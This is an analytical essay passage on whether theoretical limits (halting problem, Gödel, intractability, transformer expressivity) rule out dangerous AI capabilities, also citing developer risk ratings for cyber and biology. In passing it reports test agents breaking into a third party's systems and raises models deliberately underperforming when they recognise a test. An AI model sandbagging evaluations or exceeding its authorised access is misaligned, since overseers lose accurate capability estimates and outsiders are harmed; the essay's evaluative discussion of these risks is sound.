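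In computer security, too, a tool can find flaws in a program without understanding it. In the late 1980s Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had students feed random characters to standard Unix programs, and about a quarter or more of the programs crashed or froze. Some such crashes reveal flaws that an attacker can use. Security teams now find many flaws with fuzzers, which are much better versions of the tools used in Miller's experiment.

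These examples show that a narrow and inhuman system can match experts at a hard task, but not that this is possible for every task. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can easily play millions of practice games. Finding software flaws is similar, because a computer can run a program repeatedly and check whether an attack worked. Laboratory biology is much less like this, since experiments are slow and can fail for reasons nobody identifies.

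Automated AI research falls in between. Small experiments are cheap and produce a score, but the largest training runs are expensive, and someone has to decide which ones are worth the money. Replacing a whole research staff also means replacing people with very different jobs, so generality is harder to dismiss as a requirement here than for cyberattack. But this is still generality within one industry, since a system could run an AI laboratory and be bad at cooking or comforting a friend.

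### What real operations may need and tests may miss

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that it treats a dangerous operation as a list of separate tasks. Doing each task in a test is different from making them work together in the world, where mistakes can be permanent and people are trying to stop you. I think this is the best argument for a necessity premise, because the abilities involved plainly affect success.

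Some mistakes can't be retried. Suppose that the system doing the 100-step job gets each step right only 90% of the time, and that a mistake at any of ten particular steps alerts the defenders and ends the attack. If it can retry each of the other ninety steps once, it succeeds about 14% of the time, compared with 37% if it could retry all 100. An attacker can respond by choosing more targets, and would typically succeed about once in seven attempts if the attempts were independent. They often aren't, because defenders who catch one attack warn everyone else.

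Biological weapons raise the problem of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully put into words. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had money, trained scientists and several years, and it tried repeatedly to use biological weapons in the early 1990s. As far as anyone knows, these attempts hurt nobody. It later killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. If trained scientists with books and equipment could fail to make biological weapons work, improvements in written advice may help a beginner less than they seem to.

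Current tests are not well suited to settling this. One test Turner describes, by Sequitur Research, uses harmless organisms and a simulated laboratory to measure how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself. A simulation contains only the difficulties its designers thought to include, and tacit knowledge is largely what nobody has written down, so a good score would not refute the sceptic's point.

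The need for tacit knowledge doesn't by itself establish a limit, though. People usually acquire tacit knowledge by practising while someone more experienced corrects them, and a model that can look at photographs and answer questions at any hour might do some of the correcting. The sceptic would have to show that this can never help enough to matter. The evidence from Aum Shinrikyo suggests that the barrier is high, which is a reason to lower the estimated probability of success, but it cannot show how much such advice would have helped the group.

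Long coordination is similar. An attack on a large organisation may take months, and the attackers have to remember what they have learned, avoid notice and change their plans. A test that lasts a few hours may miss a weakness that appears only over weeks. A little evidence comes from outside the tests. OpenAI reports that agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into a third party's systems, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts many AI models. This shows that agents can get into a real company's systems, but not how often they would succeed against a power grid whose operators were watching for them.

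Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. Google notes that other people may try much harder to bring out a model's abilities than it does in its own risk assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, raises the possibility that a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. A sceptic who relies on what tests leave out has to allow that tests can understate a model's abilities as well as overstate them.

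Reliability, tacit knowledge and coordination are therefore better candidates for the necessity premise than consciousness or understanding. But they come in degrees, so a limitation claim must specify a success rate that no further engineering of the same kind will exceed. Showing that real operations are harder than tests does not establish such a rate.

### Checking a limit against what systems already do

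A proposed limit must allow everything that systems in its class have already done. Suppose someone claims that no such system has a certain ability and that cyberattacks require it. If even one of these systems can carry out a cyberattack, at least one of the two claims is false. The same is true if one can do another task that needs the ability just as much. This check takes almost no effort, and it catches claims that were plausible when first made but are now out of date.

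The most important recent evidence is about cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* uses two thresholds, High for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for models that could open up unprecedented ones. In July 2026 the company was treating its best released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first model to do so.

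As evidence, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so the company built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far less text, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

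This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit new flaws. It is weaker evidence that Astra can do so in "many" systems, as the threshold requires, since the examples OpenAI describes are a browser and an operating system. It is little evidence that Astra can run a long attack against an organisation that fights back, but a model needs to meet only one of the threshold's two conditions, and the first does not require a long attack.

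These results don't refute the previous section's invented claim about software flaws, but only because that claim excludes tools, which attackers have. They don't refute a claim about models trained only to predict text either, because OpenAI also trains its models, including Astra, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for actions that succeed.

OpenAI published ratings for its next models on 17 November in the models' system card, the safety report a developer releases with a model. Mowshowitz quotes these ratings, and the table compares them with the July ratings in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

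| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November) | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Critical | High | High |

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates High for self-improvement. These ratings are OpenAI's judgements of its own models, and a company may have reasons to overstate or understate a capability. A High rating may also be partly a precaution. The biological ratings did not change between July and November. Mowshowitz reports only slight progress on the tests for Critical biological capability and doubts that either model has reached that level, but is not confident.

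The evidence on automated research is more favourable to sceptics. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI research had not significantly accelerated from end to end, although machines were taking over some parts of the work and people remained involved. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier threshold for automated research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic has since rewritten the threshold and released stronger models, so the February decision is weak evidence about its current systems.

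A claim that AI will never fully replace a company's researchers therefore passes the consistency check for now. The most promising way to develop it would be to find out what the people at these companies still contribute, and then explain why no further engineering could automate that part of the work.

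## Limits that would bind any computer

The broadest limitation claims cover every computer, so no new model, training method or tool could get around them. Some rest on undisputed theorems. But these theorems nearly always concern methods that solve every case of a problem, and a dangerous system needs to solve only some cases.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly in every case.

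To see why, suppose that a program H could correctly predict whether any program would halt on a given input. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program would halt on its own text. Contrary loops for ever if H predicts halting, and stops if H predicts an endless run. When Contrary runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about at least one program.

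A related theorem, which Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s, covers most other questions about what programs do. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever do some particular thing, such as hand control to an outsider. A perfect detector of software flaws is therefore impossible, however advanced AI becomes.

An imperfect detector is easy to write. A tool can run a program on a million inputs for a billion steps each, report any break-in that occurs, and otherwise return "don't know". It will miss many flaws but never report one that isn't there, and an attacker needs only one flaw in one widely used program. The theorem limits defenders more, because they want to be sure that no flaw remains.

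### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list, and that is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this shows minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. In outline it runs:

1. Suppose that a machine M can prove exactly the mathematical truths that a human mathematician can.
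2. By Gödel's theorem, there is a true sentence G that M cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. So M does not match the mathematician after all, and since M could be any machine, no machine does.

The third step is the weak one, because Gödel's construction guarantees that G is true only if M is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. A mathematician can prove "if M is consistent, then G is true", but M can prove that too. To prove G itself, the mathematician must know that M is consistent, and it is hard to see how anyone could know this about a system as complicated as a copy of a mathematician's mind. Mathematicians have been wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege published axioms for arithmetic in 1893, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

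Even if the argument worked, it would identify only one sentence, G, that a given machine couldn't prove, and a machine with one more axiom could prove it. Designing a pathogen doesn't require proving G. Gödel's theorem hasn't prevented AI from doing research mathematics either. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI proofs, on the same day in November, of a conjecture from the late 1970s about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need.

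### Why every language model must make mistakes

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* uses the same kind of reasoning as Turing to argue that language models will always hallucinate. Put all the models in one numbered list and all possible questions in another. Then define the "right" answer to each question as the opposite of what the model with the same number answers. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

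| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| "Right" answer | no | no | yes |

Every model gets at least one question wrong, however long the lists are. Mathematicians call this method diagonalisation, after the diagonal of bold entries. A second theorem in the paper extends the result to infinitely many wrong answers per model. Its formula for choosing which model to contradict, k mod (k + 1), always equals k, so it picks each model only once. Replacing the formula with a sequence that keeps returning to every model, such as 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on, fixes the proof.

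The theorem guarantees that there is some set of "right" answers for which every model will get something wrong. The proof constructs that set by contradicting the models' own answers, so nothing connects it with the facts about chemistry or software. A model could answer every question about chemistry correctly and still be "wrong" on a question whose "right" answer was chosen only to contradict it.

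A third theorem in the paper uses a real standard of truth, the halting problem. Any program that answers yes or no to every halting question gets infinitely many of them wrong. If it made only finitely many mistakes, a lookup table could correct them, and the corrected program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't establish an error rate. A system that errs only on multiples of a million errs infinitely often and is still right 99.9999% of the time. So the theorem sets no useful ceiling on p, the success rate that a limitation claim has to specify, and the paper's conclusion that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional" does not follow. The theorem also covers only systems that must always answer. The paper reasonably counts a refusal as a different failing, incompleteness, but an attacker whose tool gives no answer for one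 target can try another.

The paper also argues from limited storage. A model that fits in c bits can match at most about 2ᶜ different patterns of answers. There are about 1.1 trillion yes-or-no questions that are 40 bits long, so a model stored in a trillion bits cannot memorise an arbitrary answer to each. This limit matters for facts with no pattern, such as telephone numbers. People look these up in a directory, and a model with tools can do the same.

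### Do people share the limit?

There is a quick check for all these claims. Does the limit apply to people, and are people dangerous anyway?

As far as anyone knows, people cannot solve the halting problem. Diagonalisation also works on people, since nobody can correctly answer "Will you answer no to this question?" with a yes or a no. People also forget things, and their brains are finite. Yet people have built nuclear weapons, and in December 2015 attackers broke into Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to more than 200,000 customers. If a limit holds for people, and some people have the dangerous capability, then the capability does not require exceeding the limit, so the necessity premise is false.

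The check works only for capabilities that some people have had. Nobody can read a message encrypted with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message and never used again, without the key, whatever computer they have. People share this limit, but it still rules out an ability for AI, because nobody has ever had that ability. Limits like this could matter for claims about AI systems far more capable than people, although such a system might steal the key.

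A fair comparison between people and models must also give both the same resources. People work with paper, colleagues and years of practice, so a limit on a model with none of these may not apply to people.

The same check applies to intractable problems. Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that fears about superintelligence rest on an undefined idea of intelligence, and that computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory problems require, is a better guide to what AI can and cannot do. Complexity theory has exact definitions, but *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that its results mostly describe fully general solutions as problems grow without limit. Finding the shortest route through several hundred towns is intractable in this sense, but delivery firms manage with routes a few per cent too long.

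Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that people who expect AI to be weak because some problems are hard overlook how much a small advantage can matter. The slightly better of two chess players will usually win a long match, though neither can play perfectly.

### If human thought is not computation

A sceptic can reject the comparison by denying that the limit applies to people, as Penrose does. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose allows that thought may be some kind of computation, but not a kind that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out.

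Landgrebe and Smith reach a similar conclusion from the study of complex systems. They hold that no model people can make, "with or without computers", captures the behaviour of human beings. Their opponents cite the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, and infer that a computer could simulate the brain. Landgrebe and Smith reject this reply, which is reasonable because the principle is a conjecture about physics. Even if it is true, simulating a brain might take an impractical amount of time or require measurements that nobody can make.

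Even if the limit does not bind people, the sceptic must also show that the dangerous capability depends on the part of human thought that is not computable. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without simulating a brain, so playing chess at that level does not require whatever went on in Kasparov's brain.

Uncomputability cannot rule out any task whose inputs have a maximum length, because a large enough table could list a good response to each input. If an attack never involves reading more than ten million tokens, for example, there are finitely many situations, and some program responds to all of them as well as the best human attacker would, even if that attacker's mind is not a computer. A table of that kind would be impractically large, but a sceptic would still have to argue from limited resources, by showing that no program of practical size could match the attacker or that nobody could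 find one in practice.

### A proof that human behaviour is too hard to learn

The best-known argument of this kind comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that thought is computation but conclude that creating human-like AI by machine learning is intractable, so that anything engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy".

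They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as time allows. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b, and none contains errors. Ingenia can use any training method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

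Here B is the set of possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of blind guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat it. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If two out of ten behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n, a program then needs to succeed only 21% of the time. Ingenia needs to find such a program only with a probability that also shrinks no faster than 1/nᵈ.

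Van Rooij and colleagues set this very low bar on purpose. They reason that if Ingenia fails under these conditions, real engineers with messy data have no chance.

The proof uses a second problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies a source of examples, each a string of n bits with a yes-or-no label, and a maximum program length k. It also comes with a promise that one of two things is true:

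- Some fast program of length at most k predicts every label correctly.
- No program of length at most k does noticeably better than a coin toss.

"Noticeably" means with a success rate above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), for a fixed δ between 0 and 1. With n = 100 and δ = 1/2, this is about 50.1%. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling which of the two cases holds is NP-hard, even though they are so far apart. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and a fast method for an NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for every problem in NP.

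Van Rooij and colleagues connect the two problems by a reduction, which turns any solution of one into a solution of the other:

1. Suppose that a fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations, its labels as behaviours, and k as the limit on program length.
3. Run M many times on examples from this source, and collect the programs that it produces.
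4. Test each program on new examples and keep the best.
5. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does better than chance.

If a perfect program exists, each run of M has some chance of producing a program that beats a coin toss, and enough runs make at least one success nearly certain. If no program can beat a coin toss, every program M produces will score about 50% on the tests. This procedure is fast and almost always gives the correct answer. But a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance would contradict Hirahara's result, on the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, so M does not exist.

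Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They infer that existing AI systems must make errors that "cannot be contained to be small", and that these systems look human only in lenient tests. They also argue that engineers cannot build abilities such as language and reasoning separately and then join them, since that would amount to a fast method for building the whole.

Comparing AI with people does not settle whether this limit holds. People show that humanlike behavior is possible, but the claimed limit is on whether engineers can find a program that produces it.

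### Two meanings of D

Guerzhoy's main objection is that the proof covers the wrong distribution. The problem arises in the second step of the reduction. Van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D both for the distribution of human behaviour and for the source of examples in Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof supposes only that M can learn human behaviour, but the reduction then applies M to strings and labels that may have nothing to do with people. M might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on these strings, in which case the final answer could be wrong and no contradiction follows. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe Perfect-vs-Chance as having "no special connection to human cognition".

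One can save the reduction by assuming that M learns from any source of examples that a fast program could generate. The proof then works, but it shows only that no fast method learns every easily computed pattern. Computer scientists have taken this for granted since the 1980s. For example, a cryptographic hash function quickly scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly predict the output from examples. Human behaviour has far more structure than such output. People's chess moves mostly follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar.

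Van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only distributions from which a fast program can draw examples. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction is much too weak, because it still allows hash functions and strings that no person would produce.

Guerzhoy illustrates the objection with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof works the same way if "the labels of ImageNet photographs" replaces "human behaviour", because the only fact it uses about the examples is that a fast program could generate them. It would follow that learning to label ImageNet photographs is intractable, but a neural network learned to do it in 2012. The same proof would imply that even learning to tell light pictures from dark ones is intractable.

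Guerzhoy also points out that any real learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. A method could have a bias that suits human behaviour, even though no bias suits everything. This possibility is an obstacle to repairing the proof, rather than a separate mistake in it.

The most natural repair relies on people's ability to follow almost any recipe with pen and paper. Some recipes produce results that nobody can predict from examples, so parts of human behaviour are unlearnable. But if the examples include the written steps, the recipe may be much easier to learn, and if they include a computer program for it, learning it is probably easy. Guerzhoy grants that no method could learn to predict what a person writes using a secret one-time pad, but this is uninteresting because other people can't predict it either. Someone making this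 repair has to find an unlearnable part of human behaviour that matters.

Guerzhoy does not prove that human behaviour can be learned, or claim that the proof of the Ingenia Theorem cannot be repaired. Both sides also agree that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable, one of the main claims that van Rooij and colleagues set out to dispute. So whether learning human behaviour is intractable remains open, and the Ingenia Theorem is not evidence either way.

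A repaired theorem would still have trouble ruling out danger. It would describe how the resources needed for learning grow with n, but not the size at which learning becomes infeasible. Today's systems already clear the low bar for short situations. A random string of a hundred letters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, and language models write sensible replies most of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues can say that situations of real human complexity are much larger, but the theorem would then need to specify a threshold, and that threshold would have to be smaller than the situations an attacker has to handle.

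A dangerous system also need not be human-like. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is about matching people across all kinds of situations, and they accept that AI can play chess, because the rules and pieces are fixed.

Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest restated the claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article for psychologists. It treats the 2024 proof as settled and does not discuss Guerzhoy's criticism. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that AI systems "can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". This is a stronger claim than the 2024 paper's, which was about the next few decades, but the argument for it has not changed.

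### Hypotheses that fell in October 2026

Turing's and Gödel's theorems are proved outright, but intractability results usually show only that no fast method exists if some hypothesis is true. Two of the most widely used hypotheses turned out to be false in October 2026.

One proposed limit, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, concerned 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether some setting of yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible settings, and the hypothesis held that the worst-case time needed grows exponentially with n. It does not, as Cook (2026) reported on 27 October in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. The method in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) takes time 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n, and it also counts the settings that work. An internal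 Claude model discovered the method, and the proof exists in the proof-checking language Lean. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October.

The strong version of the hypothesis held that no method is substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ settings once the conditions can involve more variables. It implies the ordinary version, which is false, so the strong version is false too.

None of this makes 3-SAT easier to solve on a real computer. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of the two versions of OpenAI's method just tries every setting unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such an input. The hypothesis was not much of a practical barrier even when people believed it. For years engineers have used programs that solve problems of this kind to check chip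 designs with huge numbers of variables, because the cases that come up in practice are much easier than the worst ones.

The refutations do remove the support for some published limits on transformers. Attention compares every token in the input with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. In 2023 Alman and Zhao Song showed that a much faster method exists when the numbers in the calculation are small enough, and that no such method exists for larger numbers if the strong hypothesis is true. Gupta, Huang and colleagues describe that result in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2026) and show, again under the strong hypothesis, that the time must grow almost as the square of the text's length even when the list of numbers attached to each token hardly lengthens as the text does.

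Because the hypothesis has been refuted, those lower bounds are unproved. They may still be true, since refuting the hypothesis does not by itself provide a faster way to compute attention. Even if they are true, they do little to rule out dangerous capabilities. A text of a million tokens requires about a trillion comparisons each time the model applies attention, which costs money but is feasible.

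| Claim | What it assumes | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No program solves the halting problem | Nothing unproved | Unaffected |
| Some set of answers defeats every model on a list | Nothing unproved | Unaffected |
| No fast method learns every easily computed pattern | NP-hard problems have no fast solution, even with the help of random numbers | Unaffected, but the assumption is unproved |
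| Attention takes almost quadratic time | The strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | The assumption is false |

### P versus NP, and how people came about

P versus NP was still open in early December. The claim that P ≠ NP is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because it requires only that the time needed to solve the hardest problems in NP grow faster than every fixed power of n. A method that solved 3-SAT in 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis but not P ≠ NP. Aaronson had put the probability of P ≠ NP at 97%, lowered it to 95% when the hypothesis was refuted, and raised it to 96% after the November proofs about additions and multiplications settled a related algebraic question.

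The case for the Ingenia Theorem is therefore the same as it was before October, but the theorem's conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Van Rooij and colleagues expect "astronomical" computing time, but even if P ≠ NP, NP-hardness alone guarantees only that the time eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, and it might do so slowly.

Guerzhoy argues that physicalists, who hold that people are wholly physical, must accept either that P = NP or that the Earth was exponentially lucky if they also think that producing creatures that talk is intractable. Such luck is logically possible, since creatures that can wonder about their origins will find themselves on a planet where they arose, however rare such planets are. But Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP, as a minority of experts do, than to believe in that much luck.

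An easier option than either is to keep P ≠ NP and give up the belief that producing human-level language is intractable. This is the obvious choice for anyone who agrees with Aaronson's 96%, and it loses only the conclusion that the sceptic was trying to prove.

Children are closer to a counterexample to the Ingenia Theorem, as van Rooij and colleagues interpret it, than evolution is, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour. A child spends about twenty years watching people, talking to them and being corrected, and ends up behaving like a person. If thought is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then a newborn's brain runs a method that learns human behaviour in a feasible time. The child's position differs somewhat from Ingenia's, because the child also acts on the world and starts with whatever its genes provide. Nobody knows how to build a newborn's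 brain, but the theorem was supposed to cover every method, including those that nobody has invented.

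## Limits on what a network can represent

A representational limit applies to one kind of network, so it is narrower than a limit on every computer. A small change to the network, or a few more steps of computation, is often enough to remove it.

### Exclusive-or

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the simplest neural networks of the time. The example people remember concerns a linear threshold unit, which outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold t and 0 otherwise. No such unit can compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. With weights a and b, the unit would have to meet four conditions:

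1. Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 < t.
2. Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so a ≥ t.
3. Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so b ≥ t.
4. Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so a + b < t.

Adding conditions 2 and 3 gives a + b ≥ 2t, which is more than t because t is positive. This contradicts condition 4, so no weights work.

A hidden layer, a layer of units between input and output, removes the limit. One hidden unit can output 1 if at least one input is 1, and another can output 1 only if both are. Subtracting the second output from the first gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four cases, as required.

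Minsky and Papert knew this. They also proved harder theorems about larger perceptrons, for example that a perceptron cannot tell whether a picture has an odd number of black dots unless at least one of its units receives input from the whole picture. These theorems were correct but did not cover networks with more layers. They mistakenly suggested, as an "intuitive judgment", that those networks would be sterile too.

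### What universal approximation leaves out

Guerzhoy's taxonomy relies on the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and others proved in 1989. In exact terms, take any continuous function f of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any error ε greater than zero. Then there are a number N of hidden units and a set of weights such that

|f(x) − Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)| < ε

for every input x, where the sum runs over the N hidden units. The weighted sum of inputs to unit i is wᵢ·x + bᵢ, σ is a fixed S-shaped function that works as a smoothed threshold, and aᵢ is the weight on the unit's output.

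The theorem puts no upper limit on N. A function of 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ cases, and if the answers follow no pattern, storing them in the weights takes roughly that many bits. The theorem also doesn't cover training, and it allows the weights to be exact real numbers, whereas computers typically store each one in 16 bits or fewer.

The theorem's most important omission for language models is input length. The theorem fixes the number of inputs, d, so networks with 100 and 101 inputs are separate cases. But a language model uses the same weights for a ten-word question and a whole book. Theorists therefore study what a single set of weights can do at every length, and they have found limits.

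### Parity

Much of this work concerns parity, the question of whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Parity extends exclusive-or to any number of inputs, and it is a demanding test because changing any one bit changes the answer.

In a real transformer, attention averages over all available tokens, giving each some weight. Theorists first studied a simpler version, unique hard attention, which puts all the weight on the one token with the highest score. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that a transformer of this kind with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity at every length. The proof fixes some of the bits so that the highest scores fall on a few known positions whatever the other bits are. At least one of the remaining bits then has no effect on the output, so flipping it changes the right answer but not the model's answer.

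This limit disappears if one changes the rule for ties. Average hard attention shares the weight equally among all the tokens that tie for the highest score, so if every token ties, it returns the fraction of 1s. Suppose the input is 1 0 1 1 0, and each token also carries its position as a fraction of the length (1/5, 2/5 and so on) and a label, "odd" or "even". A single forward pass can then find the parity in two layers:

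- The first layer gives every bit equal weight and gets 3/5.
- The second layer attends to the token whose position is 3/5, the third one, and copies its label, "odd".

The same two layers work for longer strings. An extra token at position 0, labeled "even", handles strings with no 1s. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a transformer with ordinary soft attention that computes parity in a similar way.

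The method depends on numerical precision. To tell 500,000 ones from 500,001 in a string of a million bits, the model has to distinguish two fractions that differ by a millionth, which takes about 20 bits of precision. If precision is fixed, the method fails on strings beyond some length.

### Circuits of fixed depth

Theorists describe these limits by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of gates, each of which takes in some bits and outputs one. Its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. A problem belongs to the class AC⁰ if it can be solved by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates whose depth stays the same as the input length n grows, and whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The class TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. In both classes, a gate can have any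 number of inputs.

Majority gates make counting possible, so parity is in TC⁰, although it is not in AC⁰. Adding, multiplying and sorting numbers are also in TC⁰. The class is large, but all the work has to fit into a fixed number of successive stages.

The table gives some of the results surveyed in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026). Each row covers a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers.

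| Idealised transformer | Can compute at most | Parity at every length? |
|---|---|---|
| Each attention head picks one token | AC⁰ | No |
| Heads average over tokens, with a fixed number of bits | AC⁰ | No |
| Heads average over tokens, with bits growing as log n | TC⁰ | Yes |

The proofs convert the transformer into a circuit by building a small circuit for each part of each layer and joining these together. Because the number of layers is fixed, the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too. Averaging n numbers is the part that needs majority gates.

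"Transformers cannot compute parity" is therefore true in two rows and false in the third, and no row exactly describes a commercial model. Commercial models average over tokens with a fixed number of bits, which suggests the middle row, but they also have a maximum input length, and a large enough network can compute parity up to any maximum length. The results describe how difficulty grows as inputs get longer. A limitation claim about real systems based on one of these results has to state the length at which failures begin, and the theorems rarely give a useful figure.

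### Shuffling five cards

A proof that a transformer stays within TC⁰ shows only that it can't solve problems outside TC⁰. The standard candidate for such a problem is composing permutations of five objects, that is, working out the order of five cards after a long list of shuffles.

Suppose someone starts with the cards ABCDE and makes four moves: swapping the first two cards, moving the first card to the end, swapping the first two again, and moving the first to the end again. The order becomes BACDE, then ACDEB, CADEB and finally ADEBC. Working out the result one move at a time takes as many steps as there are moves.

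A faster way is to combine the moves in pairs before applying them to the cards. Swapping the first two cards and then moving the first to the end has the same effect as moving the second card to the end. The four moves therefore become two copies of that one, which combine into moving the second and third cards to the end. This turns ABCDE into ADEBC. All the pairs in a round can be combined at once, and each round halves the list, so four moves take two rounds and a million take 20.

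The number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, but only logarithmically. Circuits whose depth grows this way and whose gates each take two inputs define a class called NC¹. In 1986 David Barrington proved that shuffling five cards is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If a circuit of fixed depth with majority gates could do it at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class, and most experts expect they are not. Shuffles of four or fewer cards break down into stages of counting, which TC⁰ can handle, but shuffles of five do not, for the same reason that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree.

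So the claim that a fixed-depth transformer cannot track five cards at every length in a single pass rests on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n. It contains NC¹, so a proof that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ would also have shown that TC⁰ ≠ P.

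Whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ appears to have stayed an open question through the autumn, when AI systems settled many others. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the company's results as of 7 October, includes a proof that a quantum relative of AC⁰ cannot compute parity, but no title about TC⁰ and NC¹. On 24 November the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's new proof about algebraic calculations gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. A day later, Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) described two more OpenAI proofs of lower bounds, one on a problem Aaronson had expected to be nearly as hard as P versus NP. Results are arriving so quickly that anyone who relies on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ should say when they last checked its status.

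Even if the assumption is true, it may not matter for sequences of realistic length. Suppose a transformer needs four layers for each round of pairing. A model with 100 layers can then do 25 rounds, enough to combine 2²⁵, or about 33 million, moves. Training may well fail to find weights that do this, but that would be a limit on what the network can learn rather than on what it can represent.

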